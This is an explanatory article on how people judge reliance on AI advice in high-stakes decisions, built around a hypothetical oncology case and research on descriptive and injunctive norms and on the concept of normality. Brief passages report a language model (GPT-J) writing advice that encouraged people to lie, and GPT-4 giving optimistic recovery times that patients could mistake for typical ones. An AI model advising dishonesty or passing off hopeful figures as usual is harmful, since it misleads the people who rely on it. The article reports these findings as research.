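# Human reliance on AI in high-stakes decisions: how perceived frequency of use and perceived quality of AI advice combine

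## The question and its main terms

Human reliance on AI means acting on advice from an AI system. In medicine, the courts, lending and management, this advice informs decisions that can change another person's life. When such a decision goes badly, patients, colleagues and sometimes juries have to judge the person who followed the advice. Their judgment depends partly on how often they think people in that position follow AI advice (perceived frequency of use) and how good they think the advice is (perceived quality). The question is how people combine these two beliefs.

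In a hypothetical case that the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen sketched in 2019, a patient, Ella, has ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely uses Oncology-AI, a tool with the necessary regulatory approvals, which recommends a chemotherapy dosage based on her file. Her doctor, Dr. Jones, gives the recommended dosage, and the treatment harms her. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) built an experiment on this case in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, with a standard dosage of 900 mg every three weeks and an unorthodox one of 4,500 mg. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated it with American and German participants in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service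 has received its first real claims in which AI use is a possible factor.

### Common practice and good practice

One colleague might defend Dr. Jones by saying that most doctors do this, and another by saying that it is good practice. Either remark could be true without the other, although they sound alike.

| | Following the tool is good practice | Following the tool is poor practice |
|---|---|---|
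| **Most oncologists follow it** | It picks better dosages than they do, and they know it. | They have no time to check it, and it misjudges patients like Ella. |
| **Few oncologists follow it** | It picks better dosages, but most still prefer to work out their own. | It misjudges patients like Ella, and most have learned to ignore it. |

People understandably confuse how common a practice is with how good it is, because what people approve of is often also what they typically do, as Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) point out in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, an influential study of littering. They describe a mental shortcut: "If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do." The shortcut often works, but it fails when the people doing it are themselves only copying others. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2001), in *High Stakes Decision Making*, recall that people who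 bought flood or earthquake insurance in the 1970s gave as their main reason that someone else had bought it, although many of the original buyers knew little about the cost or the risk. The word "normal" adds to the confusion, since people's sense of what is normal draws on both the average and the ideal.

In Ella's case, "common" is also ambiguous because it can describe either the dosage or the doctor's habit of following the tool. In a hospital where everyone follows Oncology-AI, a doctor who gives 4,500 mg on its recommendation is giving an unusual dosage but following the usual practice. Tobia and colleagues varied whether the dosage was standard, but the tool was in routine use in every version of their story.

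### Reliance, trust, norms and quality

**Reliance** is an action. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, stress that it is a behaviour and neither a feeling nor an attitude. Dr. Jones relies on Oncology-AI if he gives the dosage because the tool recommended it. Had he already settled on 900 mg before the tool recommended 900 mg, his prescription would match the advice without depending on it. Researchers who want to catch the difference ask for an answer before the advice and another after it. They can then count how often people switch, or work out how far they move, a quantity known as the weight of advice:

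weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If Dr. Jones starts at 900 mg, sees a recommendation of 4,500 mg and prescribes 2,700 mg, his weight of advice is 1,800 ÷ 3,600, or one half.

Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, reports that reliance is usually considered "appropriate" when people follow the AI if it is correct and only then. This standard is hard to apply to Dr. Jones because he had to decide before anyone knew how Ella would respond, and a tool whose advice is better than his own judgment on average will still give bad advice for some patients.

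Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define **trust** as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help one reach one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They place it in a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. So Dr. Jones may trust Oncology-AI but leave it unused because the clinic is too busy for him to open the program. He may also distrust it but follow it because the hospital expects him to. Similarly, students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI "terrible at math" but relied on it anyway because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning.

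**Perceived quality** is a belief about how accurate or useful the advice is, and it comes first in Lee and See's chain. For example, Dr. Jones might believe that the tool picks the best dosage for 90% of patients. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, a person deciding whether to rely on advice also weighs how likely he is to be right without it and what is at stake. If Dr. Jones thinks he would pick the best dosage for 95% of patients on his own, he has a reason not to follow the tool.

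The remaining terms concern norms, and the literature uses them inconsistently. A **descriptive norm** is what people believe others commonly do. For example, Dr. Jones thinks that most oncologists follow Oncology-AI. An **injunctive norm** is what people believe others approve of. Dr. Jones thinks that his head of department would be pleased to see him follow the tool. A **prescriptive norm** is what a person believes ought to be done, in this case how much a doctor should rely on the tool. Dr. Jones can know that his department approves and still think that a doctor ought to work out each dosage himself. The inconsistency comes partly from Cialdini and colleagues, who define injunctive norms in one place as what most others approve of and in another as what ought to be done. The two are the same when a community agrees, which may be why researchers so often measure one and report the other.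 Doing so is risky when opinion about a technology is divided.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

Kunreuther and colleagues define a high-stakes decision as one that could lead to a large financial or emotional loss and would be costly to reverse. Ella's chemotherapy meets both conditions, because a dose cannot be taken back once given. Their main example is a homeowner on a riverbank deciding whether to insure against floods, who would bear the loss personally, whereas doctors and judges decide for somebody else. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) centres on decisions of this second kind, in which a person in authority already has duties towards the individual whose life is at issue.

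People are also more influenced by what others do when the stakes are high. Most people make few such decisions, so they get little practice. Kunreuther and colleagues observe that when people do not know how to make a choice, a natural way out is to adopt whatever strategy others use, which may entrench a mistake. They wrote this well before doctors had tools like Oncology-AI, so applying it to following such a tool is an extrapolation. The evidence on how stakes affect the use of AI advice is modest. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants with more at stake took longer to decide, yet tended to defer more often to the AI when it was wrong, a result the paper describes as a trend.

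### Accurate advice that it may be wrong to follow

Many philosophers and lawyers deny that whether Dr. Jones should rely on the tool depends only on how good the tool is. Anyone who agrees with them can rate the tool's advice as excellent and relying on it as wrong without contradiction.

Susienka argues that doctors and judges, by virtue of their roles, have duties to each individual patient or defendant. They owe them, among other things, what philosophers call recognition respect, the respect due to people simply as moral agents. Giving it requires someone who endorses the decision for this particular person, knowing what it will mean for that person's life, and who carries the weight of having made it. An AI system can produce a probability and a recommendation, but in her view it cannot take responsibility in this sense. So a doctor who merely passes on the system's output fails the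 patient, even if every human expert would have reached the same conclusion. Susienka adds that the habit harms the doctor, whose capacity for judgment shrinks with disuse.

Susienka doubts that it is enough to have a human sign off on the machine's recommendation, because people under pressure to conform seldom override the system and the signature then becomes a formality. This part of her argument depends on a prediction about behaviour as well as a principle. If Dr. Jones studied the recommendation, thought about Ella and reached his own judgment about the dosage, he seems to have done what Susienka asks. Her argument is strongest against a doctor who just reads the number off the screen. She also concedes that using AI may sometimes be the best option available, and that a person who has suffered biased treatment from humans may reasonably prefer it. She leaves it to public deliberation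 to decide where to draw the line.

Automation bias, or following a machine too readily, is a related worry that does not depend on recognition respect. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak form, in which people do not look at contrary evidence within their reach, from a strong form, in which they see the evidence and follow the machine anyway. They cite a 1992 simulator study in which 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine on the advice of a faulty automated checklist, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. They regard the weak form as something like negligence. The strong form troubles them because people surrender their judgment where they have a duty to exercise it. Dr. Jones would be guilty of the strong form if he saw test results that counted against the dosage but gave it anyway because he assumed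 the tool must know better.

Legal scholars have the same dispute over a "right to a human decision". *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed some form of it, typically review by a person who has the final say. The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the reasons for such a right and found that none succeeds as a matter of first principles. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) concludes that people have a claim to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes further and argues for a duty to use AI where it outperforms people. On that view, a doctor who ignored an accurate Oncology-AI would be the one who had to justify the choice.

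Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, argues that a conscientious judge who is unsure what justice requires often cannot give an explanation that matches how the decision was reached. Defenders of human judges make the same criticism of machines. Cox also faults defenders of the machine for assuming that we know what "better" means, when frequently we do not. In Ella's treatment, the better dosage could be the one that gives the best chance of a longer life or the one that spares her the worst side effects, and "accurate" has no settled meaning for this tool until somebody decides which.

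These arguments concern what is right and do not show how many onlookers share them. They do show that perceived quality and the prescriptive norm can differ for good reasons. Asking people only whether the advice is accurate therefore does not establish whether they think doctors should follow it.

### Users and onlookers

The research covers two kinds of people, and findings about them are easy to mix up. The user, here Dr. Jones, decides whether to rely on the AI. The onlooker judges the user, and may be a member of Ella's family, a colleague or a juror.

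In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked participants to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm. The employee sees whether others there usually consult an AI tool or a senior analyst, picks one of the two, and later hears that the client is unhappy with the work. Participants reported how much they would regret the choice. Tobia and colleagues instead asked participants, as onlookers, whether the doctor's decision was one that a reasonable physician could have made.

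The belief that most people around them follow the tool gives users some evidence about what will succeed and some protection if it does not. An onlooker uses the same belief as a standard for judging someone else, and it may contribute to a finding of legal liability. Dr. Jones chose without knowing how the treatment would turn out, whereas the juror hears about the harm before being asked whether the choice was reasonable. Even the imagined user in the consulting study was told which option they had chosen and how it turned out, so that study measures anticipated regret, not actual reliance on AI.

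### How the experiments work

Both studies are **vignette experiments**. Participants read a short story and answer questions about it. The researchers change one or two details between versions and keep the rest the same. In Tobia and colleagues' four versions, the tool recommended either the standard or the unorthodox dosage, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Each of their 2,000 recruits read one version and rated the decision from 1 to 7.

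In **random assignment**, a computer decides by chance who reads which version. This spreads nurses, people who distrust technology and people who distrust hospitals roughly evenly over the four groups, so a sizeable difference between the groups' average ratings can be attributed to the details the researchers changed. Vignette experiments cannot reproduce the stakes of a real decision. Readers have no patient in front of them, and Tobia and colleagues note that real jurors would also hear expert witnesses from both sides.

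An **interaction effect** occurs when the effect of one detail depends on another. Suppose onlookers rate Dr. Jones's decision on the same seven-point scale, and some of them learn that most oncologists follow the tool. If learning this raises the average rating by one point whether the tool is good or poor, the effects of commonness and quality add up. If it raises the rating by two points when the tool is good and not at all when it is poor, the two interact, because being common helps only a practice that people already think well of. Telling these cases apart takes a study that varies both details at once, since separate studies of commonness and quality could each find a clear effect without showing whether the two interact.

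The littering research provides a real example of an interaction. Cialdini and colleagues left a handbill on each driver's windshield in a parking garage, which they had either littered or cleaned beforehand, and watched whether the driver threw it on the ground. On the way to the car, the driver passed a stranger working for the experimenters, who either dropped a handbill in plain view or just walked by. When the stranger walked by, 14% of drivers littered in the clean garage and 32% in the dirty one, a gap of 18 points. When the stranger dropped the handbill, the figures were 6% and 54%, a gap of 48 points. The state of the floor mattered far more once somebody had drawn attention to it. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two gaps, 30 points.

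## How the usual and the ideal combine in judgments of what is normal

In the littering experiment, Cialdini and colleagues recorded what drivers did, whereas someone judging Dr. Jones compares his conduct with a standard of what is normal. A colleague who calls it normal to follow Oncology-AI may mean that most doctors follow it, or that there is nothing wrong with following it. Research on the word "normal" suggests that people often mean something in between.

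The main evidence comes from *Normality* (2017), by the psychologist Adam Bear and the philosopher Joshua Knobe. The paper proposes that people judge what is normal by merging their beliefs about what is average and what is ideal into a single notion. People seem to use this notion in many other judgments, such as which of several events caused an accident. None of the experiments concerned AI, so applying them to Dr. Jones is an extrapolation.

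### Television, lies and late doctors

Bear and Knobe recruited 92 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and split them at random into three groups. All the groups answered questions about the same 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. One group guessed the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and the remaining group said what a normal amount would be. Since each person answered only one version, nobody could adjust one answer to fit another. These are five of the 20 results:

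| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Hours of exercise a week | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Lies told a week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Percentage of middle-school students bullied | 27.6 | 2.3 | 27.3 |
| Minutes a doctor is late for an appointment | 17.8 | 4.0 | 18.5 |

Judgments about television show the typical pattern, in which the amount people call normal falls between what they think is usual and what they think is ideal. People thought that others watch four hours a day and ought to watch a little over two, and they called three hours normal.

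To estimate how much each belief contributed, Bear and Knobe fitted an equation to all 20 quantities:

ln(normal) = a + b₁ ln(average) + b₂ ln(ideal)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, a is a constant, and b₁ and b₂ are the weights of the two beliefs. The model uses logarithms because the quantities range from a few computer crashes a month to about 2,000 calories a day, and on an ordinary scale the largest numbers would dominate the result. The weight was 0.70 for the average and 0.33 for the ideal, and chance alone would rarely produce weights this large.

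The average alone explained 93% of the variation in normal amounts, and adding the ideal raised this to 96%. The gain looks small because the quantities differ so much in size. Most of the normal amounts can be predicted just from knowing that people eat thousands of calories and have a handful of romantic partners. A comparison that penalises an equation for each extra term still favoured the one that included both the average and the ideal by 269 to 1.

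In 14 of the 20 cases, or 70%, the normal amount lay between the average and the ideal. If it had been equally likely to fall below both, between them or above both, the figure would have been about a third. The influence of the ideal varied a great deal. For lies, the normal amount was nearly three quarters of the way from the average to the ideal, but for bullying it was very close to the average. In the only question about doctors, people called it normal for a doctor to be slightly later than average, although they wanted the doctor to be much more punctual.

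Bear and Knobe repeated the survey with a larger sample, in unpublished work, and found three of the six exceptions again. They conclude that the normal is not simply a weighted mix of the average and the ideal, and that some other factor must play a part. People may, for example, think of the median or the most common value instead of the mean. Those values can be far from the mean for something like cheating on taxes, where a few big cheats would raise the mean.

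### An invented example: doctors and AI advice

Suppose people think that doctors follow AI advice in 60% of the cases where they receive it, and that they should follow it in 30%. These figures are invented, and the weights come from questions about television and calories, so this example illustrates the equation and is not a finding about AI.

The calculation needs two simplifications. The constant a is set to zero, and the weights are rescaled so that they sum to one, which turns 0.70 and 0.33 into 0.68 and 0.32. Without them, people who thought that doctors both do and should follow the advice in 40% of cases would call some other rate normal, which makes little sense. Then:

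ln(normal) = 0.68 × ln(60) + 0.32 × ln(30) = 0.68 × 4.094 + 0.32 × 3.401 = 3.872

Undoing the logarithm gives a normal rate of about 48%. A doctor who followed the advice in 55% of cases would rely on it less than the average doctor but more than people consider normal.

Suppose an enthusiast also believes that doctors follow AI advice in 60% of cases but thinks they should follow it in 90%. This person would consider a rate of about 68% normal. The two onlookers agree on how often doctors follow AI advice, but if a doctor follows it in 55% of cases, the enthusiast will think the doctor is too reluctant to use AI, while the other onlooker will think the doctor depends on it too much.

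The 48% is approximate. Bear and Knobe (2015) fitted a version with a single weight, b for the ideal and 1 − b for the average, to the same survey in an earlier conference paper, *Folk Judgments of Normality*. They found that b probably lies between 0.18 and 0.39, which on the log scale gives a normal rate of between 46% and 53%. The published weights of 0.70 and 0.33 are standardised, so they adjust for how widely each belief varied across the 20 quantities. Refitting the equation to the published averages without that adjustment gives weights of about 0.76 and 0.31, and a normal rate of 49%. The equation fails for someone who thinks that doctors should never follow AI advice, because zero has no logarithm.

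### Large amounts, typical examples and an invented tool

The television result could be a quirk of the word "normal", so Bear and Knobe looked for the same blend in judgments that don't use the word. They began with adjectives such as "large". Calling an amount large requires a standard of comparison, and they suspected that this standard is the normal amount. They asked 101 new participants to rate how large or small a given amount was for each of the 20 quantities, then calculated the amount that people would call neither large nor small. For television this was 3.83 hours, just under the average of 4.00.

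The effect was slight, with a weight of 0.04 for the ideal and 0.97 for the average. In the 2015 paper, the same kind of experiment had given the ideal a weight of 0.23. The amounts participants saw in 2015 were spread around both the average and the ideal, while those in the later version ran from half the average to one and a half times the average. Bear and Knobe accept that this range may explain part of why the effect was weak. Because the effect shrank so much when the amounts changed, it gives the theory only modest support.

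In the next study, on typical examples, 542 participants read short descriptions of things such as a teacher, a dog and a hospital, and rated how average, how ideal or how typical each one was. Ratings of the average and the ideal both predicted typicality, with weights of 0.52 and 0.39 on a seven-point scale. Adding the ideal raised the share of variation explained from 50% to 87%.

However, the measure of typicality combined ratings of how good an example, how paradigmatic and how prototypical each description was. People can read "good example" as a question about quality. Participants rated a hospital with friendly staff and short waits higher than a crowded, slightly understaffed one as a good example of a hospital (6.60 to 4.78), but lower as a prototypical hospital (4.71 to 5.90). Some of the ideal's influence on the ratings may therefore come from the wording of the questions.

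These studies show only that the beliefs are correlated. To test whether changing a belief changes the judgment, Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool called a stagnar, so that nobody would already have an opinion about it. They showed 302 people pictures of 100 stagnars of different lengths, one second each, with a grade from A to F for how well each one hunted. They randomly varied whether most of the stagnars were short or long and, separately, which length got the best grade. Some participants then moved a slider until the picture showed a normal stagnar, and others moved it until the picture showed an average one.

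Participants who made a normal stagnar were influenced by both the average length (weight 0.23) and the best length (0.32). Those who made an average stagnar followed the average length (0.50), and the best length had a small negative weight (−0.17). So people could separate the average from the ideal when asked for the average, but they blended the two when asked for the normal. However, the two influences together explained only 15% of the variation in what people called normal.

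In a companion experiment, 389 people rated stagnars as large or small, and the weights were 0.37 for the average and 0.21 for the ideal. Bear and Knobe report that they checked the data after 150 participants, found no clear effect of the ideal, and then recruited more people, which makes a false positive more likely. They reported a corrected statistic, which was still very close to the usual significance threshold, but a new experiment with a sample size fixed in advance would be more convincing.

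Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, seem to produce a similar blend. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 weekly totals for an invented hobby called "glubbing", each with a grade, and asked for a number. The answers shifted from the average towards the totals with better grades. The researchers also asked 15 models about 500 real quantities. Their summary of the work, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports that the answers leaned towards what each model gave as the ideal, more strongly in larger models and instruction-trained ones. When GPT-4 played the part of a doctor, it tended to recommend recovery times shorter than its own estimate of the average, so a patient could mistake a hopeful figure for the usual one. An early draft, *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), gives a reason for caution. It reports a lean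 towards the ideal for 24 of 36 quantities, but GPT-4 often answered with a number near three whatever the question, including 3.7 calories a day. Since GPT-4's ideal was zero for 19 of the 36, these small numbers could easily look like a lean towards the ideal. All of these findings concern what models produce and are not evidence about how people judge reliance on them.

### Three ways the beliefs could combine

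Both beliefs matter, but they could work together in three main ways. These differ in what would happen if Ella's family learned that most oncologists follow Oncology-AI.

**The beliefs add.** On this account, the news makes Dr. Jones's conduct look more normal by the same amount whatever the family thinks of the tool. Bear and Knobe's equation has this form, except that it adds logarithms. Suppose onlookers come to think that doctors should follow AI advice in 60% of cases instead of 30%. In this invented example, if they believe that doctors actually follow it in 60% of cases, the rate they consider normal rises from 48% to 60%, a gain of 12 points. If they believe that doctors follow it in only 20% of cases, the rate rises from 23% to 28%, a gain of less than six points. The rate grows by a quarter in both cases, so the gains are equal on the log scale. A researcher could therefore find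 an interaction in percentage points that disappears on the log scale.

**Each belief changes the effect of the other.** In this case the news might help Dr. Jones a great deal with relatives who think the tool is good, and hardly at all with those who think it is dangerous. The littering experiment showed a similar interaction between the state of the floor and the sight of somebody littering. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) cites other studies which found that, where littering was already common, people littered more if there was also a message against it. Perhaps the message drew attention to how many people were ignoring it. A hospital rule against copying the tool's dosage might backfire in the same way on a ward where everyone copies it.

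All of these studies measured behaviour, and judgments of normality may work differently. Bear and Knobe compared an equation containing only the average with one containing both beliefs, but neither included an interaction term, so their results do not show whether the two beliefs interact. The equation with both beliefs could fit well even if an interaction existed.

**Frequency works only by changing beliefs about what is good.** If this is right, the news that many oncologists follow the tool helps Dr. Jones only if it persuades the family that this is good practice, because they assume so many oncologists would not do it otherwise. A relative who heard the news and still thought the practice poor would judge him as before. The account therefore predicts that learning how common something is changes people's view of how good it is, and that frequency has no further effect on their judgments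 once that view is held constant.

Deutchman and colleagues tested something close to the first prediction in six studies with 2,671 participants. People read about everyday behaviour, such as talking in a library, cheating on a test, stealing a colleague's lunch or wearing socks with sandals. In five of the studies, they rated the behaviour, answered trivia questions, and then rated it again after learning that either 20% or 80% of the people in the story were doing it. The table gives the change in standard deviations, where researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. It covers only behaviour that people see as negative, because ratings of positive behaviour were already near the top of the scale.

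| What participants rated | After learning it was common (80%) | After learning it was uncommon (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether most people would approve | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral others think it is | +0.47 | −0.11 (may be chance) |
| How moral they themselves think it is | +0.007 (may be chance) | −0.08 |
| How likely they would be to do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

Learning that many people did something changed participants' beliefs about what others approve of far more than it changed their own moral views. Participants expected this information to change other people's moral views but reported that it had almost no effect on their own. This fits poorly with the idea that frequency changes people's own opinions of what is good. It fits better with the idea that frequency changes their beliefs about what others approve of. Perceived approval accounted for only part of the effect on what participants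 said they would do.

The stagnar experiment bears on the second prediction because the grades told participants which length was best, so they did not need to infer quality from how many stagnars were short or long. The average length still influenced what they called normal. Together, the two sets of experiments make it unlikely that frequency affects judgments of normality only through beliefs about what is good. They do not show whether beliefs about frequency and beliefs about quality have additive effects or interact.

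News about AI might have a stronger or weaker effect than news about library manners. Deutchman and colleagues suggest that people rely more on what others do when they are unsure what is appropriate, and few people have had long to form a view on doctors who follow AI. But participants responded somewhat less to the news when the behaviour harmed someone, and a wrong dosage does harm. Participants who already thought a behaviour was common also raised their estimate of its approval less when they learned that it was. If Ella's family already assumes that every hospital uses AI, a lawyer who tells them so may not change their judgment much.

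### Choosing for oneself and recommending to others

People might also weigh the two kinds of norm differently depending on whose decision it is. Zou and Savani (2019), in *Descriptive norms for me, injunctive norms for you*, gave a list of 30 risky activities to 415 Americans and analysed the answers of 409. Half of the participants rated whether their peers would do each thing, a descriptive norm, and the other half rated whether their peers would think people should do it, an injunctive norm. Participants then said either how likely they would be to do it themselves or how likely they would be to encourage a loved one to do it. For each person, Zou and Savani worked out how closely the two sets of ratings moved together, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. These are the averages:

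| | What peers would do | What peers would think people should do |
|---|---|---|
| **Doing it oneself** | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| **Encouraging a loved one** | 0.59 | 0.72 |

Advice to a loved one followed what peers approve of more closely than what peers do. The paper's title implies the reverse for people's own choices, but that difference was small enough to be chance. The safer reading is that the two norms matter about equally when people choose for themselves.

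A doctor's position is arguably closer to the adviser's, since Dr. Jones decides on a treatment that Ella will undergo. If the pattern carried over, he would care more about whether his colleagues approve of following Oncology-AI than about how many of them follow it. An onlooker judging what he should have done is also thinking about someone else's choice. The study did not test whether the pattern holds for doctors or onlookers. Its participants were not doctors, the activities were personal risks, and the results are correlations, which could arise because people who like an activity assume that their peers like it too.

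### Objections to the blend

The original survey was small. It split 92 people three ways, so each average in the first table comes from about 30 guesses, and the equation was fitted to only 20 data points. Bear and Knobe also chose quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ. They needed such cases to separate the two influences, but the 20 are therefore not a fair sample of everything people call normal. The later experiments partly address these concerns, since the ideal had some weight in all of them, and the typicality and stagnar studies had several hundred participants each. They give much less support to the exact figures of 0.70 and 0.33, since the weight of the ideal varied from 0.04 to 0.39 across tasks. Researchers would have to measure the weights for reliance on AI separately.

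Another objection is that the results reflect careless use of the English word "normal", which really means "average", and not a way of thinking. In *The Average Isn't Normal*, Cowles and Knobe review the history of science and conclude that the purely statistical average is the idea that needs explaining, since scientists came to rely on it only during the nineteenth century. Before then, they commonly used an idea of the normal that openly included what was good. Medicine has kept some of this. A patient who asks a doctor "is this normal?" wants to hear that nothing is wrong, and would not be comforted to learn that most people her age have the same disease. Cowles and Knobe add that exactly how people combine the average and the good remains unclear.

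There is also evidence beyond the English word "normal". In a study published in Polish, Wysocki and Szubert found that both how often something occurs and whether people rate it as good or bad affect whether they call it normal. In the two experiments reported in *Normality and the Ordinary Concept of Disease*, how common a condition was affected whether participants called it a disease, but this effect disappeared after controlling for how normal they thought the condition was. If people judge medical decisions in the same way, learning that most oncologists follow the tool would affect their judgments only by making it seem normal to follow the tool.

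A more serious doubt is whether any individual blends the two beliefs at all. Philosophers disagree about whether "normal" has two separate meanings, one statistical and one about how things should be. Bebb (2023) argued that there is no reason to think it does, and Keller (2025) replied that there are very good reasons. If Keller is right, some participants may have heard the question in one sense and some in the other. If half the people in a group report the average and half report the ideal, the group's mean will fall in the middle, even though nobody in it thinks the middle is normal. Wysocki (2024), in *Normality*, raises this possibility about two experiments of his own, in which both goodness and frequency affected people's judgments of how normal something was.

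Bear and Knobe's stagnar experiment does not settle whether each person blends the average and the ideal or whether some people use one and some the other. Each participant made one stagnar, which Bear and Knobe could compare with the average and the ideal that person had seen. They report that 73% of the normal stagnars were on the ideal side of the average, 74% were on the average side of the ideal, and 47% were on both, and so between the two. A group in which nobody blends could produce nearly the same figures. Suppose half the participants aim for the average length and half for the ideal one, and each misses slightly in a random direction. Those aiming for the average would land on the ideal side of it half the time, and nearly always on the average side of the ideal. For those aiming for the ideal, it would be the other way round. The group as a whole would score about 75%, 75% and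 50%. People who blend imprecisely could also produce the reported figures.

If every juror blends the average and the ideal when judging what is normal, evidence that most oncologists follow Oncology-AI should make Dr. Jones's decision look a little more normal to each of them. If some jurors rely only on the average and others only on the ideal, the same evidence should sway the first group strongly and leave the second unmoved, although the mean shift across all jurors could be identical. To find out which is true, researchers would need to ask the same people what is average, what is ideal and what is normal, for enough different practices to see whether each person follows one belief or both.

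## How the two perceptions are measured

To learn how Ella's family weighs the two perceptions, a researcher has to ask both how common they think it is to follow Oncology-AI and how good they think its advice is. Small differences in wording change what the answers mean. Researchers mainly use the six methods below. The sample questions were written for Dr. Jones's case and do not come from published studies.

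| Method | Sample question | Scale | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of a number | Out of 100 oncologists whose hospital has the tool, how many usually follow it? | 0 to 100 | Average or median estimate |
| Average, ideal and normal | In what percentage of cases *do* oncologists follow the tool? (Other groups: *should* they follow it? Is it *normal* to follow it?) | 0 to 100% | Average for each group |
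| Agreement with statements | "Many oncologists follow the tool." "Oncologists approve of following the tool." | 1 (do not agree at all) to 7 (fully agree) | Average over several similar statements |
| Empirical and normative expectations | How many out of 100 oncologists follow the tool? How many think that an oncologist should? | 0 to 100 | Two averages and the gap between them |
| Paid matching | How appropriate is it to follow the tool here? You earn a bonus for giving the most common answer. | Four steps, from very inappropriate to very appropriate | −1 to 1 |
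| Subjective norm | "People whose opinion I value think I should use the tool." | Often 1 to 6 or 1 to 7 | Average over several items |

### Estimates of a number

An estimate out of 100 is the easiest answer to interpret, because researchers who know the true figure can check it. The same format works for perceived quality. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants estimated how often a prediction of what they would choose would be correct in 100 hypothetical trials. They thought an AI system could predict their choices but a random generator could not.

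The question has to make clear what people should count. Suppose 80 out of 100 oncologists use Oncology-AI, and each of those 80 follows it for half of their patients. If all 100 have the same number of patients, 80% of oncologists use the tool but only 40% of patients get the dosage it recommends. Two jurors with the same belief may then answer 80 and 40, because one counts oncologists and the other counts patients.

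When separate groups answer the questions about what is average, ideal and normal, as in Bear and Knobe's survey, researchers can compare the groups' average answers but not the beliefs of any single juror.

### Ratings of how common and how appropriate something is

Many studies ask for ratings instead of estimates. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, used ratings to study whether AI advice makes people dishonest. They asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the number, with a one-in-ten chance of earning half that number in pounds. Most participants first read short advice written by another participant or by GPT-J, a language model. The advice encouraged them either to be honest or to report a high number.

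Honest reports would average 3.5. People who read no advice reported 3.98 on average, so some were already lying. Among people who did not know who had written their advice, AI advice to lie raised the average to 4.59 and human advice to lie raised it to 4.58. Advice to be honest made no detectable difference.

After reporting, participants rated from 0 to 100 how socially appropriate, how common and how justifiable it is to report a higher number than the one rolled. Leib and colleagues treated the rating of appropriateness as the injunctive norm and the rating of commonness as the descriptive norm. These are the averages for participants who knew whether a person or an AI had written their advice:

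| Rating of over-reporting | After advice to be honest | After advice to lie |
|---|---|---|
| How appropriate | 26 | 34 |
| How common | 67 | 76 |
| How justifiable | 28 | 41 |

Ratings of both norms, commonness and appropriateness, moved with the advice, and did so similarly for AI and human advice. The evidence of similarity is stronger for commonness. The advice changed commonness ratings by 9 points, and the results are compatible with a difference of up to about 7 points between the effects of AI and human advice. The advice changed appropriateness ratings by 8 points overall, but the results are compatible with a difference of up to 13 points.

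Commonness ratings were also related to behaviour. A rating ten points higher was associated with a reported number about 0.06 higher. Appropriateness ratings had no detectable separate link to behaviour, but the analysis also included justifiability, which is so close in meaning that it may have hidden a link.

Participants gave these ratings after reporting their number, so someone who had just lied had a motive to call lying common. The scale ran from "very uncommon" to "very common", so a rating of 76 does not mean 76%. One person might call a practice very common at 50%, while another would wait until 90%. Leib and colleagues also asked about lying over a die roll, not about how common or appropriate it is to follow AI advice, so we cannot infer from their ratings how onlookers would see Dr. Jones.

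### Agreement with statements

In *Recommended to you*, Geber and Stahel (2026) used agreement scales to test whether a recommendation changes what people think others do and approve of. They showed 1,021 social media users in Switzerland a post about digital immortality, the use of chatbots or avatars to interact with people who have died. Depending on the group, a label attributed the recommendation to an online friend, an algorithm, or an algorithm that had picked the post because it was the most read. A control group saw no label.

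Participants then rated statements from 1 to 7. Statements for the descriptive norm began "Many of my social environment" and described these people drawing attention to the topic, sharing information about it or discussing it. Statements for the injunctive norm were that the participant's social environment "finds it important" to do these things. Participants also rated matching statements about social media users in general, and others about considering digital immortality for oneself. Averaging several statements reduces the influence of each one's peculiarities, provided that people answer them in a similar way. Answers to a statement about signing an initiative to ban digital immortality did not fit the rest, presumably because people who want a ban do not want a digital replica of themselves, so Geber and Stahel had to drop it.

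The labels had no detectable effect on perceived norms. Geber and Stahel suggest that norms may shift only after repeated exposure, and that the topic may have been too unfamiliar. The labels may also have been easy to miss. People who had seen the friend label averaged only 3.03 out of 7 when asked whether social contacts had recommended the post, and 3.09 when asked whether it had appeared without a recommendation. The other groups averaged about 2 for social contacts, so the label had some effect on recall, but many people seem to have overlooked or forgotten it. The study is therefore better evidence about a single small label than about months of seeing an algorithm's recommendations.

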